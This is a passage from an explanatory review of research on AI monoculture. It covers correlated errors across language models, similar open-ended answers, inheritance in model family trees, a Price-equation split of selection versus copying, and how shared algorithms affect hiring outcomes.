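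*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but takes the human range from earlier research instead of testing people on the same questions.

### Similar models or hard questions

Independent models would also share errors if some questions were hard for everyone or had a tempting wrong option. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a baseline that gives each answer option its own difficulty. The correlations between models became much weaker, and some turned slightly negative.

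But Jo and colleagues had to estimate question difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide real similarity. If every model in a sample is nearly the same, a question that all of them miss looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models did not appear correlated, but correlations among them emerged as models from other developers were added.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. A claim of monoculture by behaviour therefore depends on the choice of baseline, much as a claim of monoculture by trait depends on the choice of tolerance.

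Measuring difficulty by how much people disagree avoids part of this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs already had labels from 100 people. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Independent models with the same error rates at each level of difficulty would have reached about 94%. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap when Kohli used three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% with ten.

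Kohli also converts the average error correlation φ between k voters into an effective number of independent votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ). With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

This is good evidence that the models are more alike than the difficulty of the sentence pairs would explain, though what is hard for people may differ from what is hard for a language model. The answer key was also a majority opinion, and some of the pairs were ambiguous. But the models' errors leaned in a common direction. When all nine were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", which was the human majority label for only 16.5% of the pairs.

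### Open-ended answers

A request for a poem or a slogan has no correct answer, so accuracy cannot explain why models respond to it similarly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Randomly paired answers, usually to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

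Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. In the original models' answers, pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of the same-request pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported under one sampling method, so the effect is smaller with this better comparison but still present.

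Newer models can still give very similar answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 of them for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The share was 90.2% in the original study's answers, which they reanalysed. But people have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a matched sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which compared language models with people and found that the models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than the people's did.

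How similar the models' answers are also depends on the prompt. Telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés made their answers more varied by several measures, and the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that AI coding assistants appear to standardise code style while programmers' overall approaches remain diverse.

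### Family trees of open models

Models could behave alike because they descend from the same model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and traced which ones were derived from others. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantisations, which store the same weights with less precision. Such copies probably add very little variety in behaviour.

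Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, which list properties such as licence, language and task. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more like each other than like the parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce.

If fine-tuning shifts a trait by a common amount s plus a random amount with variance v, the average squared difference is s² + v between parent and child, but 2v between siblings, because siblings share the shift s. Siblings are therefore closer to each other than to their parent only if s² is larger than v.

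Individual properties also changed in consistent directions. Children tended to support fewer languages than their parents and moved toward English. About 15% of children had a different licence from their parent, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Documentation shrank to about half its length.

These are changes in the models' records, and their behaviour may change differently. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from how the records are kept. Fine-tuned models, unlike base models, have a tag that links them to their parent, and about 30% of derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated.

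### Separating selection from change during copying

A population can become more alike because some models leave more descendants than others, or because the descendants change in the same direction. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these effects. Let z be a parent's trait, w its number of descendants, and Δz the average difference between the descendants and the parent. The change in the population's mean trait is

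Cov(w, z)/w̄ + average of (w·Δz)/w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of descendants. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of change during copying. The replicator equation contains only selection, because it assumes exact copies.

Suppose three chatbots have formality levels of 2, 4 and 6. Developers build one new model from the first, one from the second and four from the third. They then train every new model on the answers of one popular chatbot with a formality of 2, which moves each model's formality halfway toward 2.

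| Stage | Formality | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Exact copies | 2, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 2.33 |
| After further training | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.5 | 0.58 |

Selection raises the mean by 1, and the further training lowers it by 1.5. An observer who saw only the parents and the finished models might conclude that developers preferred casual chatbots, although the most formal parent had the most descendants. Selection accounts for only 16% of the fall in variance, so the finished models are alike mainly because they learned from the same teacher.

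Making this calculation for real models requires three kinds of data: each model's parents, how many descendants or how much use each parent gained, and how parent and child behave on the same test. None of the following studies has all three. Laufer and colleagues have data on models' parents and descendants, but not on their behaviour. Kim, Goel and Jiang and their colleagues measured behaviour but did not trace each model's success. Zhang and colleagues' OpenRouter records cover use and capability, but no other behavioural trait.

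A partial test looks feasible for open-weight models, since Hugging Face has model family trees and a leaderboard with models' answers to individual questions. It would leave out most of the heavily used commercial models, whose developers rarely disclose the models' full ancestry.

### The rival causes

**Shared base models.** The component-sharing hypothesis is the idea that models built from common parts make common errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues (2022) with its empirical grounding. The clearest example in Kim and colleagues' data is a pair of Llama models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. One of them is apparently an extension of the other to images.

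But known family ties explain only part of the general pattern. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models assess whether claims were true, and used two methods to read each model's assessment from its internal activity. Their error correlations, and Chen's from a smaller pool of 15 models, show how much a shared family adds to the correlation.

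| Study | Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, method 1 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, method 2 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The models' errors were strongly correlated, but the correlation did not clearly differ between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

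Some models may have undisclosed ties. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and the new model learns the stronger one's mistakes along with its knowledge. If every model moves halfway toward the same teacher, the variance falls to a quarter of its original value, as in the example above. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training data written by other models may explain some of the similarity they found, but say that the causes are unclear. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer partly to avoid the effects of distillation, but this does not rule out distillation between developers.

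Deployed models may be alike because developers train them on much of the same public text, and because post-training then teaches them to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites 2025 research supporting each explanation. One study traced biases in language models mainly to the initial training data, with instruction training second. Another found that training on human ratings made outputs much more alike. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis also fits a role for post-training, because the link between accuracy and shared errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The studies measured different things, so both explanations can be right.

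**Selection on common benchmarks.** If developers all keep the versions that do best on the same tests, their models should converge on the traits those tests reward. They need not converge on the same wrong answers, since a test gives no credit for them, but an AI judge can reward a mistake it would also make. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

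If developers choose their judges from the models already in use, a new model scores better the closer it is to the existing ones. This resembles the payoff a(x − y)² with a < 0, which rewards only conformity. The experiment shows that judges favor models similar to themselves, but it doesn't measure how much this preference has contributed to the similarity of models on the market.

In the Price equation, choosing among finished models counts as selection, while shared data and post-training act during copying. Distillation can count as either, depending on whether the analyst treats the teacher or the developer's previous model as the parent. Heavy use of one base model counts as selection even if developers chose it for its licence, because the equation measures which traits gained descendants, whatever the reason.

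### When shared errors do harm

Similarity is harmless when models agree on correct answers. It causes trouble when people rely on one model to catch another's mistakes. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each fail on 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both fail on 9.8% of those claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this rate to 8.2%, while reducing each model's error rate to 15% instead lowers it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing the second model from another family made little difference in practice. The rate of joint failure fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

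Shared errors also make majority voting less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

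A shared algorithm can also lower the quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed this for firms that compete to hire.

Suppose two firms, in random order, each hire one person from a pool of one strong and two weak applicants. A human evaluator ranks the strong applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. An algorithm ranks the strong applicant first 70% of the time, second 10% and third 20%. If both firms use the algorithm, the strong applicant gets a job whenever the shared ranking puts them in the top two, which is 80% of the time. If each firm uses its own human evaluator, the first firm hires the strong applicant 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm prefers the strong applicant to the remaining weak one 65% of the time, so the strong applicant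 gets a job 82.5% of the time overall.

Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm, which raises its chance of hiring the strong applicant from 41% to 54% if its rival uses a human evaluator, and from 35% to 40% if its rival also uses the algorithm.

The loss depends on how accurately the algorithm and the humans rank applicants. An algorithm that ranked the strong applicant first 80% of the time and second 10% would get them hired 90% of the time, more often than the two humans would. Kleinberg and Raghavan likewise say that monoculture does not always lead to worse outcomes, though the conditions under which it can lead to them hold in many standard models. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

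A more common worry is that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Once one firm hires the top applicant, the next hires the runner-up. Sharing an algorithm can raise or lower a particular social group's risk of being shut out, depending on how biased the available algorithms are.

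Kim and colleagues simulated both situations with real CVs. When each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen language model ranked highest, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with an expected 0.3% under independent random rankings. But when each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because they tended to receive several offers. The firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when they used recent models from different companies, which were more accurate than a random selection but also more alike in their errors.

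Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different algorithms contain more information than one of similar quality, and are more likely to give unfamiliar kinds of applicant a chance. They add that a single algorithm could combine all the others and do at least as well as they do together, but they are unsure whether this is practical. The benefit also depends on how different the algorithms are, since nine algorithms that overlapped as much as Kohli's judges would add little more than one extra opinion.
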